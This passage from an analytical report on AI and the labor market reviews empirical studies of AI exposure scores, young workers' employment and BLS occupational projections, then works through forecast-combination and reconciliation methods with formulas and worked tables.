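Fast food workers and customer service representatives accounted for more than two-thirds of the combined growth. The other occupations together grew by about 2.6%, less than half the rate for all jobs. Excluding the two largest gains is bound to make the record look worse, but the reassuring total depends heavily on them.

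Handel also separated ten occupations that earlier computers had probably not affected, such as truck drivers and janitors, from 17 that they probably had, such as telemarketers and cashiers. The first group grew by 13.9%. The second grew by only 2.7%, less than the 7.1% BLS had projected, so the warnings about office and sales work had some basis.

But the second group had been growing slowly for years. Its growth was 3.4 percentage points below total growth in 1999–2009 and 3.9 points below in 2008–18. The two periods come from different data sources, so the small increase in the gap means little. Handel found little support for a general acceleration of job losses, or for a break from the trends from before the recent advances in AI.

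Handel's test is stronger evidence against claims that automation had already begun to destroy these jobs than against predictions about the 2020s. The number of translators, for example, rose by half in the decade Handel studied, but more recent data, discussed below, show a decline after generative AI arrived.

### Frey and Osborne's predictions after five years

In the Melbourne Institute working paper *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) tested Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities against employment growth in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. They gave larger occupations more weight.

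Occupations that Frey and Osborne had called high-risk grew by about 7.4% in those five years, compared with 10.9% for the rest, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0. This difference was statistically significant, but the score explained only about 2% of the variation in growth.

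Coelli and Borland then checked whether the score added anything to an older method that sorts jobs into four types, by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly manual or mental. Routine mental work, which includes office and sales jobs, grew by only about 1%, while the other three types grew by 11% to 12%. After they accounted for these types, the difference linked to the Frey–Osborne score fell from 6.6 points to 2.7 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

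The score seems to have been wrong mainly about manual work. Frey and Osborne described dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their model gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that needed more dexterity. Personal care aides, for instance, were in the high-risk group, but their numbers rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

Five years is a short test of a prediction about the next "decade or two". Frey and Osborne also said they were estimating what technology could do, not forecasting the mix of jobs. Coelli and Borland allowed for this by asking only whether the score helped explain which occupations grew faster. It helped a little, but simply predicting slower growth for routine office work would have done at least as well.

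### Young workers since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports the largest effect in the recent research. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by GPT-4's version of the 2023 ratings.

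Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall had grown from 15% in July 2025.

Older workers had no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so the effect nearly disappears in total employment. Employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% overall.

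Companies mostly cut back on hiring young people. They did not let more young workers go, and those in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. A study of layoffs alone would have missed the change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in firms with records back to 2018:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 |
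|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education matters because exposed jobs usually have more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates with weaker skills. If so, the 9-point estimate is closer to AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the 18-point estimate is better. We can't tell from the data which is right.

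The gap also began to change before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Early in the pandemic, the relative employment of young workers in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points. It had lost that gain by the time ChatGPT came out, and has since fallen about 17 points further. The researchers argue that a return to normal should have stopped at the old level, which is a fair argument that the pandemic isn't the whole explanation. But relative employment fell by roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT came out, so the timing alone gives little reason to blame AI for the later decline.

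### Whether the young workers' losses are national

Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's customer data than of the US economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey result is consistent with no gap.

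The survey and ADP agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration. In these sectors, the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while ADP shows it growing 7.4 points less. Young office workers who would once have joined a bank or a consulting firm may be finding jobs in hospitals, schools and government. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which accounts for some of the difference.

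Other data shows a similar pattern by age. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, found that exposure correlated with falling employment only among younger workers. Atkinson and Yamco judged the effect on total unemployment to be slight.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau employment records, which identify industries but not occupations. In industries with high AI exposure, hiring of early-career workers dropped suddenly relative to hiring of older workers around the release of ChatGPT. Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025, but found no evidence that they explained the sudden drop in hiring.

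A sudden drop at that moment is hard to attribute to companies using AI, because hardly any had yet reorganized work around a chatbot. Employers may have held back because they expected AI to do more later, or something else may have changed at the same time. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, also question the AI explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. Google sells AI, but their main finding is about timing. Job postings fell more in exposed occupations than in others, and Brookings notes that this began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

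How people use AI may be more informative than exposure alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude records to separate occupations where people mostly automate tasks from those where AI mostly assists them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation went with about 10 points less employment growth. Assistance had no clear relationship with employment in that age group, but it went with 2.4 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

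This fits the idea that automation replaces beginners, and it is the study's most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the decline. But Anthropic released the usage data in March 2025, more than two years into the period. Companies that had already stopped hiring juniors might have turned to automation to get the work done, so the finding doesn't show that anyone could have used the data to forecast the decline. The 2023 ratings are more plausible as a forecast, because Eloundou and colleagues published them before most of the decline happened.

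### Unemployment among workers of all ages

At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The gap between the groups had widened only slightly since ChatGPT came out, and the increase could easily have been chance.

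The study estimated that it could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point, so it should detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%. But the exposed group is a quarter of the workforce, and one percent of that group is roughly 400,000 people. AI could therefore have put a few hundred thousand people out of work without the study detecting it.

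Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to people who never get hired. The survey lists no previous occupation for first-time job seekers, so researchers can't assign them exposure scores. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Stanford's policy institute SIEPR reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026 and says AI may be part of the cause.

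Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month. Since 2022, the rate at which they entered highly exposed occupations had fallen by an average of 14%, while the rate for unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month. The fall was only just statistically significant, and there was no similar fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired into exposed occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, found different work or gone back to school. Still, the finding is similar to the ADP result, though weaker, and it comes from separate data and a different exposure score.

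In 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag of EIG found even less cause for alarm using the Felten score and the same household survey. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force or moving into less exposed occupations more often either.

This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of AI. The exposed workers were better educated, and unemployment tends to rise more slowly for educated workers when hiring weakens. Without AI, the gap in their favor might have been larger. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with other scores, two of the five showed unemployment rising by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among exposed workers than among other workers. Both scores came from AI models applying the 2023 rubric, so the two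 results aren't independent.

The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing, which should speed up if AI is replacing workers on a large scale. The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but this had started before generative AI became widespread. None of the lab's measures of exposure, automation or assistance was related to changes in employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a summary by the researchers, describes the labor market as broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

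The ADP study and these null results are compatible, because a large fall in hiring for a small age group can leave the unemployment rate and the overall mix of occupations almost unchanged, at least for a few years. If companies kept hiring fewer juniors, the effect would become more visible, because there would eventually be fewer workers in the older age groups too.

### Clerks fell and managers grew

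In a 2026 newsletter post, the economist Gad Levanon argued that exposure scores rank office jobs in the wrong order. He used the BLS survey of employers, which covers about 1.1 million establishments, to compare each occupation's growth with average growth in the industries that employ it. This helps distinguish occupations that make up a shrinking share of companies' jobs from those whose industries are shrinking.

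Levanon then compared this adjusted growth in 2023–25 with exposure scores for 29 groups of white-collar occupations. The correlation was +0.28 for the Felten score and +0.05 for the Eloundou score. If exposure led to job losses, both should have been clearly negative.

The table shows adjusted growth per year, relative to the average job, for some of the occupations and groups:

| | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
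|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Office and administrative supervisors | +1.2% | −2.4% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |

Employment of customer service representatives fell 4.2% a year relative to the average job, or about 8% over two years. BLS's newest projections, from August 2026, show it falling about 8.5 points behind over the whole decade from 2025 to 2035. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Levanon removed the effect of industries and BLS didn't, but the projection implies that the recent decline will slow sharply.

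The two correlations are weaker evidence than the table. With only 29 groups, a correlation smaller than about 0.37 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The true correlation behind the +0.28 could therefore be zero, and the one behind the +0.05 could be about −0.3. Levanon's conclusion that "the rulers are broken" is too strong for a sample this small, although the results don't support the scores.

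The choice of occupations also helps explain why Levanon's results differ from the ADP study's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar declines for young workers with five other exposure measures, including Felten's. But Levanon compared only desk jobs, while they compared all kinds of jobs, so much of the difference they found was between desk work and manual work, which the scores distinguish well. When they looked only at occupations in which more than 70% of workers had degrees, they too found much smaller differences between more and less exposed jobs.

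### Work that follows a procedure

Levanon argues that a job is vulnerable when it is codifiable, meaning that companies can reduce it to a procedure and check the result. A records clerk and a manager may have the same share of tasks that AI can do, but little remains of the clerk's job without those tasks. The manager still has to persuade people, coordinate their work and take responsibility for the outcome. O\*NET's task lists barely capture responsibility, so a score based on task counts tends to leave it out.

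The idea also fits some differences between similar occupations. Employment of computer programmers, who write code to someone else's specification, fell in 2023–25, while employment of software developers, who design the software, grew by about 2% a year. Graphic designers and translators lost jobs too. Their work takes skill and isn't routine in the usual sense, but a customer can often judge the finished product without knowing how it was made.

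Other cases fit Levanon's theory less well. General office clerks, with 2.5 million jobs, hardly declined, and secretaries did better than before. Levanon suggests that earlier software had already taken over the secretaries' routine tasks, leaving work that requires judgment, but admits coming up with this explanation after seeing the numbers. The whole theory was also largely developed after the fact. Levanon didn't score occupations for codifiability in advance and then test the score, so nobody knows yet whether it would predict better than the scores it is meant to replace.

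Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested a similar-sounding idea by measuring how much occupations rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and formal teaching. Occupations that relied on it more had slower growth in entry-level jobs, but the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for education. Their measure counts knowledge of law as codified, so it would tend to flag lawyers as at risk, whereas Levanon regards lawyers as fairly safe because of the judgment they exercise.

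Levanon's analysis covers occupations with about 46% of employment, because its industry adjustment works only for occupations spread across several industries. It leaves out most of healthcare and education. The recent period is just two years long, and BLS cautions against using this survey for comparisons over time. Part of the fall in programmer employment comes from employers reclassifying programmers as developers.

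A reader commenting on the post argues that companies hired too many customer service and administrative staff between 2020 and 2022 and would have cut them even without AI. Levanon's adjustment can't rule out this explanation for the clerical decline, because it removes only changes that affect a whole industry. Comparing clerical employment in 2025 with its path before the pandemic would help test the reader's explanation. If companies were only correcting their earlier hiring, employment should settle near that path, and a fall well below it would need another cause.

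Levanon calls the estimates a lower bound because the survey pools three years of data and contains little from 2025, when more companies were adopting AI. That is reasonable if AI caused the decline, but if overhiring caused it, newer data should show a smaller decline.

### What a null result can mean

A study may find no relationship between exposure and employment for two main reasons. AI may have had little effect on employment so far, in which case even a perfect score would show no relationship. Or AI may have affected employment, but in different jobs from the ones the score ranks highest.

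The figures on AI use support the first reading. Generative AI saved about 2.2% of work hours in mid-2026. Under the assumptions used earlier, savings of that size would change total employment by perhaps 1% or 2% at most. The EIG and Yale Budget Lab studies cover earlier periods, when the savings were smaller, so their null results would be unsurprising even if the scores were right.

To illustrate the second reading, suppose clerks and managers have the same high exposure score and the same number of jobs. If AI eliminates 8% of the clerks' jobs and helps create 8% more for managers, average employment in the exposed group doesn't change. The study reports no effect, although many clerks are out of work. Levanon's table shows a somewhat similar pattern, and so do the ADP results that separate automation from assistance.

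Anthropic's study partly tests the second reading. Its score gives automation more weight than assistance and ranks customer service representatives second of all occupations, so it should avoid some of the problem. Massenkoff and McCrory still found no clear rise in unemployment in their most exposed group. The test is too insensitive to rule out the second reading, though, because that group also included financial analysts and other professionals, and because a company can shrink its customer service department by not replacing people who leave.

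Not every decline in clerical work is an AI effect that the scores failed to predict. Routine office work was already growing much more slowly than other work in 2013–18, before generative AI. A new score that ranked clerks at the top would probably have predicted their decline well even if AI had contributed nothing. Such a score would still be useful to a student choosing an occupation, but it could mislead a researcher trying to measure AI's effect.

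Levanon's testable predictions include declines within two or three years for claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators, all of which were still growing or roughly flat. A decline in claims adjuster employment won't help much in judging which method is better, because BLS had already projected a 5.1% fall in its previous round, for 2024–34. A steep decline before 2029 would be more informative, since it would suggest that BLS had the direction right but underestimated the speed.

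## Combining scores and projections in one forecast

An exposure score that predicts employment less well than a BLS projection can still improve the projection if it contains information the projection lacks. For the 2010s, BLS projections alone accounted for 26% of the variation in how fast occupations grew, and adding an older automation score raised that to 34%. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a generative AI score.

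### Atalay's test

The 34% comes from Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, who compared BLS's projections for 2010–20 with what happened between 2010 and 2019. Atalay measured growth in each occupation's share of the workforce, so errors about total employment didn't affect the result. The comparison also included Frey and Osborne's probability of automation and an offshorability index, which averaged Blinder's ratings with a similar set by two other economists.

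| Predictor | Variation in growth accounted for, 2010–19 |
|---|---|
| BLS projection | 25.6% |
| Frey–Osborne automation score | 18.5% |
| Offshorability index | 6.5% |
| BLS projection and automation score together | 33.9% |

The automation score added 8.3 percentage points to the share of variation explained. That is less than the difference between decades in how much the BLS projections explained, which was only 16.3% for 2000–10.

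To combine the two predictors, Atalay fitted an equation to the outcomes:

growth in share = 0.087 + 0.880 × BLS projection − 0.160 × automation probability

Atalay then used the equation to forecast 2019–29, multiplying the result by 10/9 because the data covered nine years instead of ten. If BLS projects that two groups of occupations with automation probabilities of 0.97 and 0.30 will each lose 5% of their share, the equation predicts a loss of 12.5% for the first and 0.6% for the second. Atalay found a gap of about this size between financial clerks and supervisors of sales workers. BLS expected the two groups to decline at similar rates, but the combined forecast had the clerks declining by about 12 points more.

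### Why the score added 8.3 points

The separate figures for BLS and the automation score add up to 44.1%, above the 33.9% for the two combined. The projections already contained some of what the score could explain, because BLS tended to project slower growth for occupations that Frey and Osborne considered automatable. The correlation between the two predictors was −0.31.

With two predictors, the share of variation they account for together (R²) depends on three correlations:

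R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between the BLS projection and actual growth, r₂ is the correlation between the automation score and actual growth, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two predictors. The square roots of 25.6% and 18.5% give r₁ = 0.506 and r₂ = −0.430. r₂ is negative because more automatable occupations grew more slowly. R² is therefore (0.256 + 0.185 − 0.135) ÷ (1 − 0.096) = 0.339, which matches Atalay's result.

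The next table changes only the correlation between the predictors:

| Correlation between the predictors | Variation accounted for together | Added by the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.1% | 18.5 points |
| −0.31 (actual) | 33.9% | 8.3 points |
| −0.6 | 28.1% | 2.5 points |
| −0.8 | 25.8% | 0.2 points |

If the score and the projections had been uncorrelated, adding the score to the forecast would have explained as much extra variation in growth as the score explains on its own. With a correlation of −0.8 between them, adding the score would have explained almost nothing extra, even though the score alone would have predicted growth just as well.

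Even if a score correlates only weakly with the BLS projections, it also has to predict growth well to add much to the forecast. The offshorability index had almost the same correlation with the projections, −0.30, but by the same formula it would have added only about 1.2 points because it predicted growth poorly.

The automation score may have helped mainly by correcting a known weakness in the projections. It correlated at 0.79 with a measure of how routine an occupation's work is, and BLS has repeatedly underestimated the shift away from routine office jobs. A simple measure of routine work might have helped just as much. Coelli and Borland's results support this, since the score added little in their data once they accounted for routine work.

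### Limits of the result

Atalay used 100 broad occupation groups, one of which combines therapists, nurses and veterinarians. A student choosing between those careers needs a forecast for each, but Atalay notes that the predictors were less accurate for detailed occupations. The drop in accuracy may be large, since the Frey–Osborne score explained only about 2% of the variation in Coelli and Borland's more detailed data, although they studied a shorter period.

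Atalay also fit the equation to the same decade it explains. Any extra predictor improves the fit a little by chance, but with 100 groups and two predictors, the standard adjustment lowers the 33.9% only to about 32.5%. A bigger concern is that the relationship may have changed since 2019. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2010, because Frey and Osborne didn't release their score until 2013.

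R-squared can also make a forecast look better than it is, because it ignores errors in the average growth rate and in how widely growth varies across occupations. Suppose BLS projected employment growth of 5%, 10% and 15% for three occupations, and the actual changes were −20%, 0% and 20%. The R-squared would be 100%, because a straight line fits the three points perfectly, but the first projection would be wrong by 25 percentage points.

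The BLS projections in Atalay's study mostly did not have this problem. When BLS projected 10 points more growth for one group than another, the first group grew about 10.8 points more on average. BLS therefore got the typical size of the differences roughly right in that decade, despite large errors for particular kinds of work.

### Weighting two forecasts

Atalay's equation is one kind of forecast combination. The simplest kind is a weighted average of two forecasts of the same quantity, with weights that add up to 1. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger made the method popular. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on it.

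Averaging helps most when the forecasts miss in opposite directions. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces Bates and Granger's original example, two sets of monthly forecasts of airline travel in 1953. In July one forecast was 24 units too high and the other was 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. In April the forecasts were 18 and 22 too low, so their average was still 20 too low. Over the whole year, the mean squared error was 196 for one set, 188 for the other and 150 for the average.

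Bates and Granger also worked out the best weight for the first forecast:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the two forecasts' errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The formula assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average.

As an invented example, suppose BLS projections of occupational growth typically miss by 20 percentage points, forecasts from an exposure score miss by 25, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Then w, the weight on the BLS projection, is (625 − 250) ÷ (400 + 625 − 500), or 0.71, and the weight on the score is 0.29. If BLS projected 10% growth for an occupation and the score implied a 4% decline, the combined forecast would be 6% growth. Its typical error would be 18.9 points, slightly less than the 20 for BLS alone.

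The gain depends heavily on how closely the errors are related:

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on BLS | Best weight on the score | Combined error, best weights | Combined error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 19.5 | 21.9 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the score doesn't improve the combined forecast. At 0.9, its best weight is negative, so the combined forecast moves away from the score. A negative weight can make sense in theory, but it requires knowing the correlation very precisely.

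The errors in the two employment forecasts could easily be highly correlated. For example, neither a BLS projection nor a forecast based on an exposure score would have accounted for the pandemic if made in 2014, so both would have missed its effects on the same occupations.

### Why equal weights often do as well

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the size of the errors and the correlation between them from past results. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat more sophisticated weights, a finding researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from limited data.

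Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show how much such errors cost. In the simplest case, where the estimated weight is unrelated to the forecasts themselves, it adds this amount to the squared error:

variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

In the invented example, the squared error is 357 with the best weights and 381 with equal weights, so knowing the best weights would reduce it by only 24. The variance of the difference between the forecasts is 525, so an estimated weight does worse than equal weights if its standard error is above about 0.21, the square root of 24/525. Estimating the weight more precisely than that would take roughly 15 independent past outcomes.

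BLS projections cover hundreds of occupations, but their errors aren't independent. If the best weighting of scores and projections also changes from decade to decade, the number of decades observed matters more than the number of occupations. BLS has evaluated only a handful of ten-year projections, some of which overlap, and no exposure score for language models is even five years old.

As a compromise, Smith and Wallis support setting the weights by the size of each forecast's past errors and ignoring the correlation. In the example, this gives weights of 0.61 and 0.39 and a combined error of 19.0, close to the lowest possible error of 18.9.

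Equal weights work only if both forecasts are reasonably accurate. If the score typically missed by 40 points instead of 25, the equal-weighted average would miss by 26.5, more than the BLS projection alone. A new exposure score with no record could be that inaccurate, so giving it half the weight by default would be risky.

### Correcting a repeated error

A forecaster can also improve a projection without an exposure score, by correcting for past errors. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the errors in the airline example tended to persist from one month to the next. When they added half the last error to each new combined forecast, the mean squared error fell from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than combining the forecasts had produced. Correcting by about half the last error also often helped in a US survey of economic forecasters.

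BLS's errors for office work have persisted too. Its 2014–24 projection overestimated the share of jobs in office and administrative support by 1.44 percentage points. Subtracting half of that error from the projected share for 2035 would remove about 1.3 million jobs, on top of the 752,100 that BLS already expects the group to lose.

This correction is only a rough illustration, because ten-year projections provide far fewer errors to learn from than monthly forecasts, and BLS may have changed its methods in response to past mistakes. But the correction gives exposure scores a harder standard to meet. A score that only lowers the forecast for office work may do no more than this simple correction would.

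### Turning a score into a growth rate

An exposure score isn't a forecast of employment, so it can't go straight into a weighted average with a BLS projection. It first needs calibration, which means using past outcomes to convert it into a growth rate. Atalay's results for the automation score alone give an example:

growth in share over nine years = 0.105 − 0.227 × automation probability

An occupation with a probability of 0.9 would lose 9.9% of its share, and one with a probability of 0.1 would gain 8.2%. Atalay's combined equation calibrates and weights in one step, so its coefficients don't have to add up to 1.

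The conversion applies only to the score that produced it. Suppose someone put the 2023 language model ratings into Atalay's combined equation in place of the automation probability, using the 94% and 90% from the start of this report. After converting the BLS projections into changes in share and the results back into numbers of jobs, the forecasts would be:

| Occupational group | BLS projection, 2025–35 | Atalay's equation with the 2023 ratings |
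|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% | −0.1% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | −10.4% |

These forecasts look precise, but no evidence supports them. Atalay's coefficient comes from a score that rated production, office and transportation jobs as the most automatable, and nothing suggests that the coefficient also applies to programmers.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares seven exposure scores and finds that those released since 2020 tend to be higher for occupations with higher salaries and more complex work. Frey and Osborne's score and another from 2018 fall or stay flat as salary and complexity increase. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, the average of five exposure measures has a correlation of 0.30 with wages.

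Calibrating a new score on the 2010s could produce a positive coefficient, because many well-paid professional jobs, which tend to have high exposure scores, were growing then. The equation would then forecast more jobs in occupations more exposed to language models, although hardly anyone used language models at work in that decade. Levanon found a slightly positive relationship between the Felten score and growth among white-collar occupations even in 2023–25.

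Using only data since ChatGPT's release avoids that problem but leaves very little data. Lund and colleagues report that in Dominski and Lee's study, which compares 2022–23 with 2024–25, each 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. If these were differences in growth, an occupation with 80% exposure would have fallen 28 to 43 points behind one with 30% in about two years. That is hard to reconcile with the ADP payroll data, in which employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew only about 2 points less than total employment in more than three years. A forecaster could get very different results depending on which study they used to convert exposure into employment growth.

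Calibration also has to avoid counting the same effect twice. BLS already expects AI to reduce the number of customer service representatives, so subtracting the full effect of their exposure from the projection would double-count some of that reduction. A combined equation avoids this by measuring only the information the score adds to the projection. But BLS now consults exposure scores more than it did in 2010, so an equation fitted to older projections would probably still subtract too much.

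An exposure score would be most useful if technology changed faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes, but calibrating on data from the 2010s means assuming much the same pace of change as the Bureau does.

### Combining many scores

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, combined exposure scores with one another instead of with a projection. They used state records from 2010 to 2020 to calculate the risk of unemployment for each major occupational group, by state and month:

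unemployment risk = people receiving benefits ÷ (people receiving benefits + people employed)

The best of 12 measures of exposure to AI, robots and earlier software accounted for 10.7% of the variation in risk. It was a 2016 revision of Frey and Osborne's approach. Frey and Osborne's original score accounted for 0.1%. All 12 measures together accounted for 29.8%.

The researchers also added the scores to a model that already included workers' education and skills, the state, the year and the month. This raised the share of variation the model accounted for from 57.4% to 75.5%. They conclude that different scores capture different aspects of exposure. The scores overlapped very little, since on average one accounted for only 11% of the variation in another, and weakly related predictors can account for much more variation together than alone. Lund and colleagues cite the result as a reason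 for policymakers not to rely on a single score.

But the data contains only about 22 occupational groups. If each score has one value per group, the 12 scores can only explain differences between 22 group averages. Twelve columns of random numbers would typically account for 57% (12/21) of those differences. So the combined model may capture which groups had high unemployment without explaining much about why.

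Frank and colleagues tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to nine-tenths of the records and predicting the rest. If they divided the records at random, as is usual, the model could have been fitted to construction unemployment in the months just before and after the month it was predicting. The test would then show that the model can fill gaps in the record, which is much easier than predicting a new decade.

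The coefficients are also hard to interpret as effects of AI. With the other scores held constant, occupations with higher language model exposure had slightly lower unemployment risk. But the data ends in 2020, before language models could have affected many jobs. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they applied scores to years before the scores existed, and that their results don't establish cause and effect.

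Unemployment risk also differs from the outcome BLS projects. Its correlation with an occupation's share of employment was only −0.13, and in Nebraska's computer and mathematical occupations both rose. The scores also helped the researchers predict the size of each occupation's employment share, but a BLS projection requires predicting how that share will change.

### A test for the current scores

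Several studies use current exposure scores and Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections together without checking a combined forecast against outcomes. Yin and Ogut used exposure to explain the projections, and BLS merges five scores into its exposure categories without converting them into growth rates.

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues selected occupations with language model exposure scores above 0.5, then sorted them by whether BLS expected them to grow, stay stable or decline. Among people who changed occupation, the odds of entering a declining occupation rather than a growing one were 5.2 times as high for those leaving a declining occupation as for those leaving a stable one. This suggests that a poor projection matters for workers who try to move, but it doesn't show whether the exposure score made the projection more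 accurate.

A proper test could start with BLS's 2022–32 projections and the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, both from 2023, and follow these steps:

1. Choose one score in advance. If researchers tried 20 worthless scores, about one would look statistically significant by chance.
2. Fit an equation like Atalay's to each detailed occupation's change in share between 2022 and 2025. BLS published its 2025 job counts in August 2026.
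3. Publish the equation and apply it, unchanged, to the 2025–35 projections.
4. Compare the forecasts with actual employment in 2028, 2030 and 2035.
5. Make the same comparison for constant shares, past trends, BLS alone, and BLS combined with past trends.

The most important comparison is with the forecast that combines BLS projections and past trends. If adding the score doesn't improve that forecast, the score probably only identifies jobs that were already declining. Researchers could get an early answer by fitting the equation to some major groups of occupations and testing it on the others, although this wouldn't show whether the relationship lasts.

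The dissimilarity index, the share of jobs that a forecast puts in the wrong occupation, would be a better measure of success than R-squared. Reducing BLS's latest figure of 9.8% by a twentieth, to about 9.3%, would put about 830,000 more jobs in the right occupation. If the occupational codes changed before 2035, researchers could convert them as BLS did for its latest evaluation.

Early comparisons would need care, because BLS doesn't project the years in between. The result can also depend heavily on the starting year, as it does for software developers. If their number had grown at a constant rate from 2022 to the level projected for 2032, there would have been about 1,708,000 in 2025, close to the actual 1,717,800. The same calculation from 2023, using the next round of projections, gives about 1,749,000, which is 31,000 too high. Most of the growth between 2022 and 2025 came in the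 first year. Repeating the test from several starting years would make it less sensitive to such jumps.

Researchers could also check Atalay's forecast for 2019–29 in 2030 without refitting anything, because its coefficients have been public since 2020. The result would apply only to the Frey–Osborne score and to a decade that included the pandemic, but it would show whether the 8.3-point gain holds outside the years it came from.

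If a language model score added nothing to the forecast between 2022 and 2025, it could still become useful later. Wang and colleagues describe research showing that when the underlying process shifts suddenly, a forecast that used to add nothing can become the better one, while the one that used to be better fails badly. AI was saving only about 2% of work hours in mid-2026, so an early failure would be weak evidence of how the score would perform in a period when AI saved ten times as much.

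## Scenarios, expert forecasts and totals that must add up

Changing the projection for one occupation affects all the others, because employment across all occupations must add up to the total. The correction in the last section would lower the BLS projection for office jobs in 2035 by about 1.3 million. If total employment stayed at 176.2 million and those jobs were spread across the other occupations in proportion to their size, the projection for each would rise by about 0.8%.

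### Sharing out the gap

Adjusting separate forecasts so that they add up to a known total is called reconciliation. The simplest way is to scale every forecast by the same percentage, but that changes reliable forecasts as much as unreliable ones. A better rule gives most of the adjustment to the forecasts that are usually furthest off:

adjusted forecast = original forecast + (its error variance ÷ sum of all the error variances) × gap

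The error variance is the average squared error, which a forecaster can estimate from past projections. In this invented example, three occupations must add up to 100 jobs, but the separate forecasts add up to only 95:

| Occupation | Forecast | Error variance | Share of the gap | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 4/25 of 5 = 0.8 | 40.8 |
| B | 35 | 16 | 16/25 of 5 = 3.2 | 38.2 |
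| C | 20 | 5 | 5/25 of 5 = 1.0 | 21.0 |
| Total | 95 | 25 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

If the total of 100 is right, it also makes the separate forecasts more accurate. The typical error falls from 4 jobs to 2.4 for occupation B, but only from 2 to 1.8 for occupation A, where it was already small.

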